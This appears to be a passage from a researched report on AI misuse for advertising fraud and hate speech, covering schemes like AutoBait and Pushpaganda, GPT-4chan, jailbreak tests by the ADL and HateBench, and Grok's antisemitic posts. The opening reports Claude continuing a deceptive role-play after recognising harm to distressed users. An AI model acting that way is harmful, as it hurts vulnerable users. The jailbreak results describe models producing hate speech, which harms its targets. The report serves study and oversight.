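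Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing or companionship app, and no single conversation revealed that users were paying under false pretences. In a few cases, including some where users mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. Refusing might have helped in those cases, but in most of the others Claude would have needed information about the business that wasn't in the conversation.

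The studio got access to Claude, which had not been compromised, through Chinese resellers. Anthropic has since banned the accounts and alerted Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio used.

There is no doubt that this output reached people, since they were writing back. Anthropic does not say how much they spent.

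## How does generated content earn money from advertising fraud?

Generative models have made it much cheaper to fill websites built to collect advertising money. So far, they have done less to supply the real or fake visitors those sites need to earn it.

### How automated advertising pays

*Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* (Herbig, Joye and colleagues) describes how an advertising slot is sold on a streaming TV app. When a viewer opens the app, it requests an advertisement from a server. The server sends out a bid request with details of the device, the app, the programme and the viewer's location, and software bids for the slot on behalf of advertisers. The winning advertisement then appears in the stream.

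Websites sell ad slots in much the same way. Advertisers pay for each click or for every thousand views, and the site's owner collects the money through an advertising network such as Google AdSense or Taboola, which usually keeps a share.

A fraudster has to fake a place where advertisers would want to appear, an audience, or both. People did this long before ChatGPT. Google (2018) described an operation called 3ve that generated billions of fraudulent bid requests using fake websites and more than a million internet addresses, many of them belonging to infected home computers.

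A generative model mainly helps fraudsters create the website where the ads appear, because an advertising network is more likely to accept a site that looks like a working publication.

### AutoBait

AutoBait used generative models for more of its work than any other well-documented scheme. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe it as a network of more than 200 websites that looked like independent lifestyle blogs but shared the same generated articles and pictures. All three work for DoubleVerify, which checks where its clients' advertisements appear.

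Investigators usually have to judge from a site's appearance whether a model wrote it. In this case they had direct evidence because the operators had accidentally left their production system, including their instructions to the models, in the sites' public code.

The system produced slideshows on subjects such as alarming symptoms, with pictures meant to look like phone snapshots. Slideshows suit a site that earns money from advertising because each slide adds space for more advertisements. An article could have 56 slides with eight banners each, and new advertisements replaced the old ones every few seconds. Even without the replacements, a reader who reached the end would have loaded 448 advertisements.

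DoubleVerify estimates that an article cost less than $2.25 to produce. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports this as what the operators spent, but it is calculated from the price of the commercial image model they used. At four cents a slide, a 56-slide article would cost $2.24, and shorter ones would cost less. The estimate leaves out web addresses and anything the operators paid to attract visitors, so DoubleVerify overstates the profit when it calls all further income "pure margin".

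Even the longest articles are very cheap to generate. If advertisers paid 25 cents per thousand ad views, a low price that the security company Bitsight assumed for another scheme, each of these articles would need about 9,000 ad views to cover its cost. Twenty readers could supply that many by reaching the last slide.

The whole network may not have earned much, though. DoubleVerify says it showed tens of millions of advertisements, and at 25 cents per thousand, every ten million would bring in $2,500. The real price could have been several times higher, but DoubleVerify has published no revenue figure.

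### Pushpaganda

The group behind Pushpaganda used generated news to attract real people. The security company HUMAN exposed the scheme in April 2026. Abel, Parthasarathy and colleagues explain how it worked in *Pushpaganda Manipulates Google Discovery Feeds with AI-Generated Content to Spread Malicious Notifications*.

The group ran 113 websites with sensational stories on topics such as government payments or a $100 phone with an implausibly good camera. These stories appeared in Google Discover, the personalised news feed shown on Android phones and in new Chrome tabs. HUMAN could not tell whether the group had paid for the placement or manipulated Google's rankings.

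A reader who opened a story saw a request to allow notifications, which people often accept just to get to the page. The site could then send alerts to the reader's phone. Some imitated arrest warrants, bank deposits or a missed call from "Mom". Tapping an alert opened another of the group's sites, with more advertisements and often another request to allow notifications. On some sites, tabs left open in the background also cycled through the group's pages automatically, loading new advertisements each time.

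The audience was therefore partly real and partly automated. HUMAN treats all the views and clicks as invalid because the users had not meant to visit these pages. It counted about 240 million bid requests in the busiest week, but does not say how many people allowed the notifications or lost money to the financial scams the notifications led to. The scheme began in India and, according to TechRadar, spread to the United States, Australia, Canada, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

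HUMAN attributes the articles and pictures to AI, partly because many of them show typical signs of AI generation. The generated stories drew people to the sites. After that, the scheme relied mostly on notifications such as "missed call from Mom", which can be written without a model.

Some advertisements on the sites were deepfakes in which celebrities or doctors appeared to endorse a product. Many hosted image and video services restrict fake endorsements by real people, so safeguards could plausibly have hindered this part of the scheme. HUMAN does not identify which tools the makers used.

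### Generated sites with a fake audience

In a scheme called Genisys, the generated sites had almost no real readers. IAS, another company that checks advertising, found mobile apps that secretly opened browser windows in the background and loaded a network of nearly 500 websites. The operators had built most of these sites with generative tools, and the layouts and article structures were so similar that the sites were effectively interchangeable. The scheme used 115 Android apps, according to Descalsota in *Google, IAS bust AI ad fraud scheme infecting 25 million devices globally*.

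Cheap content helped the operators mainly by letting them quickly replace blocked sites. They also made visits seem to come from hundreds of unrelated apps, many of them very popular.

IAS worked with Google, which removed the apps from its store. Bid requests from a representative set of the apps then fell by more than 95% and stayed near zero. Generating more articles would have earned the operators little without the apps. IAS expects the developers to try again, because many of them have published new apps after losing old ones.

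Fraudsters have also started using models to help fake the audience. In *The Fuyao Enterprise*, Falé investigates a scheme that used cheap TV streaming boxes, some of which apparently came with the fraudulent software already installed. When the television was off, the boxes posed as mobile phones and clicked on advertisements on the operators' own websites, whose articles seem to be machine-written. When it was on, they passed strangers' internet traffic through the owner's home connection, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes.

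The operators had trained a small vision model to recognise buttons, menus and advertisements on a page. Older click-fraud software follows a fixed script and often breaks when a website changes its layout. A program that can recognise an advertisement is less likely to break. The operators had also written code to let OpenAI's GPT-4o decide where to click, but they seem to have abandoned it.

Falé, who works for Bitsight, traces the scheme to a Chinese company called Fengwo Group. KrebsOnSecurity asked the company for comment, but the message bounced because the inbox was full.

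Fraudsters can also rent devices to act as an audience. In November 2026, Google banned the manufacturer Videostrong over a backdoor in 1.3 million of its TV boxes. *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertising fraud groups had paid for access to the boxes.

### SlopAds and NewsJunkie

Despite its name, there is little evidence that the SlopAds scheme was built on generated content. *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* (Abel, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) describes 224 Android apps with more than 38 million downloads in total. At the scheme's peak, HUMAN counted 2.3 billion bid requests a day.

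Much as in Genisys, the apps opened hidden browsers and loaded game and news sites that the operators owned. The fraud ran only if the user had installed the app after clicking one of the operators' advertisements. If someone found the app directly in Google's store, as an investigator might, it behaved as described.

HUMAN chose the name because the apps looked mass-produced and because the operators' server hosted AI-themed services. HUMAN also saw the operators training an AI tool there, but does not say that a model made the apps or wrote the sites. Digiday calls the AI branding a veneer over the underlying mechanics, which seems fair.

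The NewsJunkie fraud scheme, which HUMAN announced in July 2026, didn't need generated articles. The fraudsters forged bid requests that claimed to come from people watching streaming television, mostly local news. Much of this advertising reaches the viewer as part of the video stream, so investigators can't check that the device exists by running code on it, as they can with an advertisement on a web page. Advertisers also pay considerably more for a slot on television than for one on an ordinary website.

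HUMAN Security (2026) puts the peak at nearly two billion bid requests a day for a single seller. One local news app for Jacksonville, Florida, accounted for 42.2 billion bid requests in two months, about 360 times as many as the next-busiest local news app in HUMAN's comparison. The app had only 185 reviews. Houston, Phoenix and Chicago topped the list of places where its viewers supposedly lived, and Jacksonville came 21st.

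Herbig and colleagues mention generative AI only in connection with the profile pictures of some people who supposedly worked for the sellers. A few of the pictures showed signs of being AI-generated, and others came from strangers' profiles.

Older schemes reached similar volumes without generated articles. According to HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence and Research Team*, one called ICEBUCKET produced 1.9 billion requests a day by faking television viewers. Another, PARETO, made 650 million a day using nearly a million infected phones. The Drum (2021) quotes an explanation of how the operators of one such network made its devices pose as smart TVs and collected money without showing any advertisements. Camu, a Brazilian scheme from 2024, reached 2.5 billion requests a day with pirated content, which was presumably cheaper than writing articles and much better at attracting people.

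### Why bid requests are not money lost

A bid request only offers an advertising slot for sale. Many requests find no buyer, and a seller may send several requests for the same slot through different exchanges. Fraud filters block some requests before anyone bids, and a network may later withhold payment for clicks it judges to be fake.

| Scheme | Where the advertisements were meant to appear | Audience | Largest published count |
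|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBait | More than 200 generated sites | Apparently people | Tens of millions of advertisements shown in total |
| Pushpaganda | 113 sites with generated news | People, and tabs that changed page by themselves | About 240 million bid requests in a week |
| Genisys | Nearly 500 sites, mostly generated | Hidden browsers in mobile apps | Hundreds of millions of bid requests in total |
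| Fuyao | At least 144 sites, apparently generated | TV boxes posing as phones | About 38,000 devices in a day |
| SlopAds | Game and news sites of unknown authorship | Hidden browsers in mobile apps | 2.3 billion bid requests a day |
| NewsJunkie | Streaming TV apps, mostly local news | Invented viewers | Nearly 2 billion bid requests a day for one seller |

At 25 cents per thousand ads, SlopAds would have made $575,000 a day if it had sold every slot it offered, or $5,750 if it had sold one in a hundred. HUMAN could not tell Digiday how much the scheme cost advertisers, so nobody outside the scheme knows which figure is closer.

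Falé estimates revenue for the TV boxes by assuming that each one makes ten clicks a day at ten cents each and earns another 25 cents from views, which is a thousand views at 25 cents per thousand. That is $1.25 a day per box, or $47,500 a day for the roughly 38,000 boxes that Bitsight detected. These prices and click rates are guesses, and nobody has published the operators' accounts.

The number of boxes is uncertain as well. Falé notes that 38,000 may be too high, because one box can appear under several false identities, or too low, because Bitsight could see only some older models from one brand. The report's largest estimate, up to $40 million a year, assumes about 120,000 boxes, a number taken from Fengwo Group's website, which advertises 120,000 "AI digital humans" for hire. Falé suspects that these "digital humans" are a cover for the boxes, though the claim may just be marketing.

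The $40 million also looks too high on Falé's own assumptions. The report allows for networks rejecting 30 to 40% of the activity and for 30% of the slots going unsold. Applying both deductions gives about $23 million to $27 million a year for 120,000 TV boxes, and roughly $7 million to $8.5 million for the 38,000 that Bitsight detected.

Loss estimates for single schemes tend to be much smaller than the bid counts might suggest. According to PPC Land, a digital advertising news site, DoubleVerify estimated that ShadowBot, which faked more than 35 million mobile devices in early 2025, cost unprotected advertisers $2.5 million, or about seven cents per fake device. The site also lists StreamScam, a 2021 television scheme that reportedly wasted $14.5 million.

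PPC Land also repeats a claim that fraud takes 15 to 25% of the world's advertising spending. That would equal 10 to 17 StreamScams for every billion dollars spent. Most fraud may well go undiscovered, but the same article reports DoubleVerify's finding that 9% of advertisements in campaigns without advance fraud protection never reached a human, although the share was as high as 25% in some deals. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because advertising as a whole would probably not do worse than the typical unprotected campaign.

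Figures for AI's share of the problem are even harder to use. In the press release *ADEX*, Sultan (2026) reports that AI was involved in 52% of the fraud schemes that the company ADEX detected. The figure is a share of schemes, not of money, and "involved" could cover anything from one generated picture to an entire network of websites. Companies that sell fraud protection publish most of the numbers in this field, and they benefit when the problem looks large. Their descriptions of how a scheme worked are usually more reliable than their estimates of what it cost, because outsiders can check the apps and websites.

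### Poor websites and fraudulent ones

A made-for-advertising site with real visitors may be a bad place to advertise, but it is not necessarily fraudulent. The advertiser gets what it paid for if a person sees the advertisement on the site where the advertiser agreed to place it. Fraud occurs when somebody fakes the visitors or lies about which site is selling the slot.

AutoBait is a borderline case by this standard. DoubleVerify treats it as fraud and says the operators deliberately tried to mislead readers, but does not report that bots visited the sites. If the visitors were people, the strongest complaint is that the operators disguised one content factory as 200 independent blogs.

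Synthetic Echo, an earlier network of more than 200 mostly generated sites, is easier to classify as fraud. Some of its addresses imitated well-known broadcasters, according to DoubleVerify's *The Rise of AI-Generated Slop Sites* (2025). The operators also copied the public files where real publishers list who may sell their advertising, and used them to divert those publishers' income (Digiday's *‘We’re seeing an immense uplift in the scale’*), which would be fraud even if a person had written every article.

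By contrast, DoubleVerify has discussed generated recipe sites as a problem of quality and authenticity. An advertiser may not want its ads beside a recipe nobody has cooked, but some people will still read the recipe.

The companies don't always keep to this distinction. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks that advertise AI companions and send anyone who clicks to paid search results and generated pages full of advertisements. These networks drew more than two million visits a month in early 2026. DoubleVerify estimates that one of them could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and Digiday calls the tactic a type of fraud. The tactic misleads visitors, who wanted a chatbot, but they may well be real people.

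It is unclear whether advertisers are spending more or less on made-for-advertising sites. KampaignLab's *Ad Fraud and Made-for-Advertising Sites* (2026), a marketing blog, says that the sites' share of spending fell from 15% to under 1% among advertisers whose accounts had been audited. TechRadar's *AI is scaling a billion-dollar fraud problem, and you’re the victim* cites a study in which placements on these sites rose 14-fold in a year and estimated losses rose 533%.

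Both could be true. Advertisers who pay for audits are probably better at avoiding bad sites, and KampaignLab also reports that the number of available slots grew. The second study also implies that the average loss per placement fell by more than half, possibly because many new sites are driving prices down.

Google has focused on how these sites get their traffic, which doesn't require it to work out whether a model wrote an article. It changed Discover to keep out low-quality, manipulative content like Pushpaganda's, and HUMAN Security's *HUMAN’s Satori Researchers Identify Novel Ad Fraud and Scareware Threat, Pushpaganda* says the fix was already in place when HUMAN announced its findings. Google also removed the Genisys and SlopAds apps from its store, and its security software warns people who still have them.

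Google is also one of the networks that pay the sites. Falé found that the operators of the TV boxes had registered with AdSense and Taboola using shell companies and false identities. Falé counts both networks among the victims, because they spend heavily on detecting bots and the operators deceived them. But a network takes a share of each fraudulent sale, so it also profits unless it catches the fraud and refunds the advertiser.

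### Did any of these schemes need a compromised model?

None of the main investigations describes a compromised model. AutoBait's operators used a commercial image model to make pictures it would normally produce, and even told it to avoid explicit nudity. Sites that depend on mainstream advertisers have good reason to keep their content inoffensive, so an uncensored model would offer them little.

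A model with its safeguards intact might refuse to invent medical facts, but a request for a slideshow about symptoms is otherwise as ordinary as one for an article on brightening a kitchen. If the model refused, a fraudster could reword the request, switch to another model or copy other people's articles. The vision model in the TV boxes had no refusals to remove because it only recognised objects on a page.

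Stolen access could still save these groups money, since ten thousand of AutoBait's longest articles would cost $22,400 at the price DoubleVerify calculated. Criminals combine AI with stolen keys in other kinds of fraud. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking fraudster who used stolen keys and a jailbroken version of Gemini while stealing credentials and running a cryptocurrency scheme.

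Investigators of advertising fraud study websites, apps and bid requests, and rarely see how the operators got access to a model, so they could easily miss the use of a compromised one. Even AutoBait's exposed code, which named the image model and contained the instructions, did not show who was paying for the model.

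## How well do models produce hate speech, and does moderation catch it?

Hate speech is easier for safeguards to recognise than filler for advertising sites, because the harm is usually visible in the words or pictures. A model can therefore refuse to produce it, and a social media company can remove it. Both defences often fail, even when nobody has compromised the model.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released a video about a model he had trained to write like the users of /pol/. This board on the anonymous forum 4chan is known for racism, antisemitism and far-right conspiracy theories. Kilcher started with GPT-J, a base model without refusal training that WormGPT reportedly used a year later, and trained it on about 134.5 million posts from the board.

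He called the result GPT-4chan and had it post on the board without telling anyone. The first bot posted under a Seychelles flag, and users soon grew suspicious. The Gradient attributes this to how often the bot posted. The Next Web adds that many of its replies had no text. Human users also post replies without text, but they usually attach a picture, which the bot could not do. Some users suspected a bot, and others suspected undercover government officials.

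Kilcher switched the bot off after 48 hours. Most users had not noticed that nine more of his bots had been running for the past day. The bots made more than 15,000 posts that day, over a tenth of all posts on the board. He then improved them and ran them for another day, and by the end they had made more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

Critics described the bots' posts as 30,000 hateful comments, but that count is probably too high. Some of the posts were blank, and Kilcher said others were somewhat incoherent statements by the bots about themselves.

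Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, wrote on Twitter that no research ethics board would have approved Kilcher's experiment, and Fortune (2022) quotes the objection that he had experimented on people without their consent. Hundreds of researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning the deployment. Kilcher called the deployment a prank. He said that /pol/ users expect bots and very bad language, and asked for a concrete example of harm that existing models could not have caused.

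Kilcher may be right that a few days of extra abuse made little difference to a board that already received about 150,000 posts a day. This defence is weaker for his decision to publish the model on Hugging Face. As The Gradient points out, a model already trained to produce hate speech saves the next person much of the work, whether or not anyone has documented harm. Hugging Face first restricted access and then removed the model, but people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times and posted copies elsewhere.

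### What the Anti-Defamation League tested

Developers have since trained most well-known models to refuse requests for hate speech. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how well this works in 17 open-weight models for *The Safety Divide*, published in December 2025. Researchers put ten requests to each model ten times and collected 1,700 responses. Some requests sought antisemitic claims or Holocaust denial, while others sought information about weapons or possible targets.

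The researchers searched the responses for telltale words and phrases to calculate three rates: how often a model refused, how often it used a disclaimer or fictional framing to get around its own rules (which the ADL calls evasion), and how often it produced harmful content. They combined these into a "guardrail score":

score = (a × refusal rate) + (b × (1 − evasion rate)) + ((1 − a − b) × (1 − harmful content rate))

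The weights *a* and *b* depend on the request, and refusals count for more when the request is plainly dangerous. On a scale of 0 to 100, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99, but it refused almost everything, so the ADL left it out of most of the results. Among the other models, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest with 84 and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest with 57.

The ADL's scoring formula rewards refusal even where an answer would be better. If refusals carry half the weight for a request that repeats an antisemitic stereotype, a model that rebuts the stereotype every time, without evasion or harmful content, scores 50, while a model that always refuses scores 100. The ADL acknowledges this problem. GPT-5 scored 75, well below the older GPT-4o's 94, and the ADL suggests that this may reflect GPT-5 giving partial, safer answers where GPT-4o would refuse.

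Searching for keywords could also mislabel harmless responses. The ADL's examples of harmful words include "racist" and "discriminate", so software could mark a response as harmful because it explains why a stereotype is racist. People reviewed some responses, but the ADL accepts that some errors may remain.

The results for single requests are easier to interpret. Models produced harmful content in 14% of their responses to the request for Holocaust denial. The highest rates were 68% for requests about weapons and 44% for requests about places an attacker might look for. Those results are worrying and lower the overall scores, but they are not about hate speech.

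JTA's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* (2025) questions the ADL's claim that open-weight models are "easily" manipulated, because some of the test requests used long, far-fetched cover stories. The test is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. This objection matters less for a determined propagandist, who can copy another person's wording or use a version of the model with its refusals removed.

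The test concentrates on antisemitism and extremism, reflecting the ADL's remit, so a high score does not show that a model would refuse to produce hate speech about other groups, such as Muslims or disabled people. The ADL describes the study as exploratory and uses the results to argue for strict controls on open-weight models in government.

In a separate test between August and October 2025, ADL analysts gave 50 hateful or extremist requests to each of four video generators. ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reports that the tools complied "at least 40% of the time". The 40% figure is for OpenAI's Sora 2, which refused the most requests, at 30. Google's Veo 3 refused ten, Hedra's Character-3 two, and the original Sora none. Together, the four tools made a video in 158 of 200 attempts, or 79%.

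Sora 2's result may overstate how well it blocks hateful requests, because the ADL had shown OpenAI several of the requests after testing the original Sora, and Sora 2 refused those. On the other hand, some requests relied on obscure slogans or coded references that many people would not recognise either. The videos also did not always match the request. Sora 2 was the best performer in the test, but OpenAI discontinued Sora in March 2026.

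The ADL's more recent *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) uses more than 25,000 conversations to test whether models recognise and rebut antisemitic and extremist claims. Anthropic's Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. These scores are not comparable with the guardrail scores, because a model that repeats nothing hateful could still do badly here if it fails to challenge a conspiracy theory.

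### Can detectors recognise hate speech written by a model?

If a model writes something hateful, an automated detector may still catch it. Social media platforms and AI developers use detectors to rate how hateful a text looks. Developers have mostly trained them on posts by people, so it was unclear how well the detectors would work on text from a model.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, asked six models to write about 34 groups, defined by characteristics such as race, religion, gender and disability. Half of the requests were negative and half were positive or neutral. The researchers sent each request in its plain form and with each of two known jailbreaks, and ran each version three times, which produced 11,016 responses. Two people labelled the responses by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 7,838 responses left after discarding refusals, 3,641 were hateful.

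The models produced hate speech in response to 45% of the jailbroken requests, compared with 9% of the plain ones, even though only half of the requests in each group were negative.

The researchers then ran the samples through eight detectors, including Google's Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation and several free ones. They rated each detector with an F1 score, which penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, with the highest going to TweetHate, a free detector trained on tweets.

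Performance also depended on which model had written the text. Perspective scored 0.878 on GPT-3.5's writing but 0.621 on GPT-4's. False alarms seem to explain much of the drop, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that better models write hate speech that is harder to catch. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless samples, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective flagged more than half of GPT-4's harmless samples. A platform with this problem would remove a lot of rude but harmless posts.

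In September 2026, Becker, Jongen and colleagues at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany published a replication, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They put the same kinds of request to the original six models and three newer ones.

| Model | Hateful responses in the original study | Hateful responses in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
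| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| GPT-5-nano | Not tested | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Not tested | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Not tested | 1,253 |

*Each number is out of 1,836 responses.*

OpenAI's models had improved sharply. Neither jailbreak still worked on GPT-4, and only one worked on GPT-3.5. This is good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with these two jailbreaks, but both were already in the earlier study, and newer ones might still work. Mistral's model produced hate speech in 68% of its responses and refused only six times.

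The four older open-weight models appear to have produced more hate speech in the replication than in the original study, even though the versions were the same. The labelling probably accounts for some of the increase. Becker and colleagues could not label 16,524 responses by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini. On the original samples, its labels matched the human ones 86% of the time, but it was much more likely to label a harmless sample hateful than the reverse. Its labels differed from the human ones most often on text from OPT, the model with the largest apparent increase.

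The detectors' results were mostly similar to the earlier ones. On the original samples, TweetHate again scored highest, with 0.844, and Perspective scored 0.819, almost the same as before. OpenAI's newer detector scored 0.838, the same as the one it replaced. Perspective still did much worse on GPT-4's writing (0.613) than on GPT-3.5's (0.933).

The score of one version of Detoxify, a free detector, rose from 0.730 to 0.811. Becker and colleagues credit an update, but their choice of cutoffs may also have helped, since they gave each detector the cutoff that scored best on these samples. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful samples about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, many of which simply contained the word "gay". The original study did not have this problem, which the researchers blame on their cutoffs.

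Both teams found that the detectors did considerably worse on posts written by people than on text from models. In the replication, no detector scored above 0.663 on the human posts. Those posts came from a separate collection, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that model-written hate speech is harder to detect. Both teams could also lower detection by altering the text, although the replication found that the original study had slightly overestimated how often this worked.

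### Grok's posts in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments and praise of Hitler on the social network X. The company had changed Grok's instructions, and no attacker had stolen access to the chatbot or altered its weights.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok over the 4 July weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Late on 7 July, the company released another update, which it later said had accidentally restored some old instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people and to pay attention to the tone of the posts it answered. xAI said that this led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

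The update was live for 16 hours. xAI paused Grok's public replies on the evening of 8 July and began deleting posts. It also said it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts*, 2025).

Musk and xAI gave several explanations. On 9 July, Musk said that Grok had been too willing to do what users asked, which partly blames the people who provoked it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company then blamed the old instructions, removed them and promised to publish Grok's current ones. But on 12 July, Musk said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the instructions and that the underlying model had absorbed too much bad material (Maginative). All of these could have contributed. If Musk's last explanation is right, removing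 a few lines of instructions would not have been enough.

Users who deliberately provoked Grok were misusing it, but they could not have changed its standing instructions. Stronger protection against theft or tampering would not have prevented the change, because xAI was authorised to make it. Grok also already had an audience because it was replying to users in public, whereas someone who generates a hateful video still has to find viewers.

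### What people have posted

For the ADL's tests and HateBench, researchers generated the hateful material themselves to measure what models can produce. Evidence about what other people have generated and posted comes mainly from campaign groups and journalists. Most of this evidence concerns pictures, songs and videos, which the detectors in HateBench cannot classify.

Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop* reported in July 2025 that racist and antisemitic videos, apparently made with Veo 3, were getting millions of views on TikTok. The most detailed count since then is *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) by CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online. CyberWell used keywords and detection software to find possible examples on five platforms, and its analysts confirmed 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts from January 2025 to February 2026, nearly all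 from June 2025 or later.

Those posts had more than 30 million views, an average of about 99,000 each, but the views were very unevenly spread. One Instagram user, who made fake news reports, accounted for 17 of the posts and nearly a fifth of the views.

CyberWell found that calls for violence, or justifications of it, were more than twice as common in this collection of 307 posts as in antisemitic posts by people. Part of the difference may be due to one generated song celebrating attacks on Israel, which spread across all the major platforms and accounts for a significant share of the collection. The finding does not show that models make people more violent in what they post.

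Platforms had removed 63.5% of the posts. The rate was 88% on TikTok, 67% on Facebook and Instagram, 28% on YouTube and 20% on X, though the X figure is based on only about 25 posts. Platforms removed 87% of posts that explicitly called for, justified or glorified violence. The posts that stayed up were more often mockery or stereotypes, sometimes labelled as satire. CyberWell warns that the overall rate does not reflect delays, since some violent posts had hundreds of thousands or millions of views before they were removed.

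The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025) covers 1,326 AI-generated anti-Muslim images and videos posted between May 2023 and May 2025. Users or researchers had reported 187 of them, and the platforms had removed one. The report gives a total engagement of 27.3 million, but about nine tenths of that is views, mostly on X. Likes, comments and shares come to around 2.8 million.

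| Source | Posts studied | How the posts were chosen | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberWell | 307 generated antisemitic posts | Keywords and software, then checks by analysts | 63.5% |
| Center for the Study of Organized Hate | 1,326 generated anti-Muslim posts | From 297 accounts known for hateful content | 1 of the 187 reported |

The gap between these removal rates is too large for the platforms' different rules about AI to explain. CyberWell is an official partner of Meta, TikTok and YouTube and reports rule-breaking posts to their moderators, who may give them more attention than most. Its collection also includes many TikTok videos, and the Indian study did not cover TikTok. Removal rates for antisemitic posts in general vary similarly. CyberWell found that platforms removed 53% of the ones it tracked in 2025, whereas the World Jewish Congress found that only 19% of 754 reported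 posts had been removed by May 2026, according to The Algemeiner's *Social Media Fails to Curb Rising Antisemitism* (2026). It is therefore hard to tell whether platforms remove generated hate speech more or less often than other hate speech.

Some people make this material for money, much like the operators of made-for-advertising sites. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed the creator of anti-Muslim pages aimed at the UK, whose Facebook videos often received hundreds of thousands of views. Meta removed the accounts after the journalists contacted it. *Hate for profit*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, describes a similar business run from Sri Lanka. One of its anti-migrant posts had 8.3 million views, but only some of the network's pictures were generated, so its audience cannot all be attributed to generative models.

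AI-generated rabbis who spread antisemitic claims on TikTok attracted more than 950,000 followers and 10 million likes, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Rabbis Spread Antisemitism on TikTok* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. A model gave these accounts a steady supply of convincing videos of fictitious rabbis, which was previously hard to get.

It is harder to connect any of this material to harm offline. The closest case is in the UK, where ISD found that people had used generated posters to promote anti-migrant protests that later turned into riots in Belfast. An edited picture that gave a police officer demonic claws also went viral. But the posters were part of a much larger campaign by far-right accounts in several countries, and organisers could have made them without a model.

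None of these investigations traces the material to a stolen key or an uncensored model. CyberWell names Sora, Veo and the music generator Suno, while the Indian study discusses Midjourney, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion. Most of these are hosted services with their safeguards in place, and such ordinary tools have often been good enough for making stereotypes and coded jokes. An uncensored model would presumably be more useful for explicit incitement, and Microsoft says Storm-2139 used stolen access to make hateful images.

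### How much hate speech online comes from models?

Nobody seems to know what share of hate speech models produce. CyberWell and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate looked specifically for generated posts, so their collections cannot show that share. *A Home for Hate* covers 679,584 posts that GPT-4o labelled antisemitic, more than 2,000 times as many as CyberWell confirmed. Comparing the two counts would not give the share either, because CyberWell checked each post by hand and was not trying to count every generated post.

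Studies that are not specific to hate speech give a rough idea of how much of it models may produce. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimated that models had made about 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts in posts about the 2024 US election. A small group of users spread most of this AI-generated content. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate of about 2.5% for Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. These figures predate the video generators behind much of what CyberWell found.

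Very little research covers forums where hate speech is common. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) examined only 66 generated pictures on 4chan and Twitter, and classed 30% as extremist or offensive.

The biggest gap in these counts is probably generated text. CyberWell's analysts identified generated posts partly from platforms' AI labels, watermarks and visible flaws, and a short hateful comment has none of these. People noticed GPT-4chan's first bot because it posted constantly and left blank replies. Someone who used a current model to write a few comments a day would be much harder to spot, and could be missing from all of these counts.

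## What limits how far the output spreads?

Generative models have done more to make content easier to produce than to help it reach people. AutoBait's operators could make an article for about two dollars, but they still needed readers and an advertising network willing to pay for those readers. If distribution is the harder part, cheaper or less restricted models will increase the supply of spam and propaganda more than the harm it causes.

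### The arithmetic of bulk messages

A bulk sender's net return per message is:

net return = (share delivered × share of recipients who respond × value of a response) − cost of writing − cost of sending

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that somebody sends a million messages and one in five arrives. One in 10,000 recipients responds by doing something that earns the sender money, such as making a purchase. If each response is worth $50, the 20 responses bring in $1,000. If writing the messages costs $20 and sending them costs $200, the sender makes a profit of $780.

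| Change (illustrative) | Income | Costs | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $220 | $780 |
| Writing becomes free | $1,000 | $200 | $800 |
| Half as many messages arrive | $500 | $220 | $280 |
| Half as many recipients respond | $500 | $220 | $280 |
| Both of these halve | $250 | $220 | $30 |
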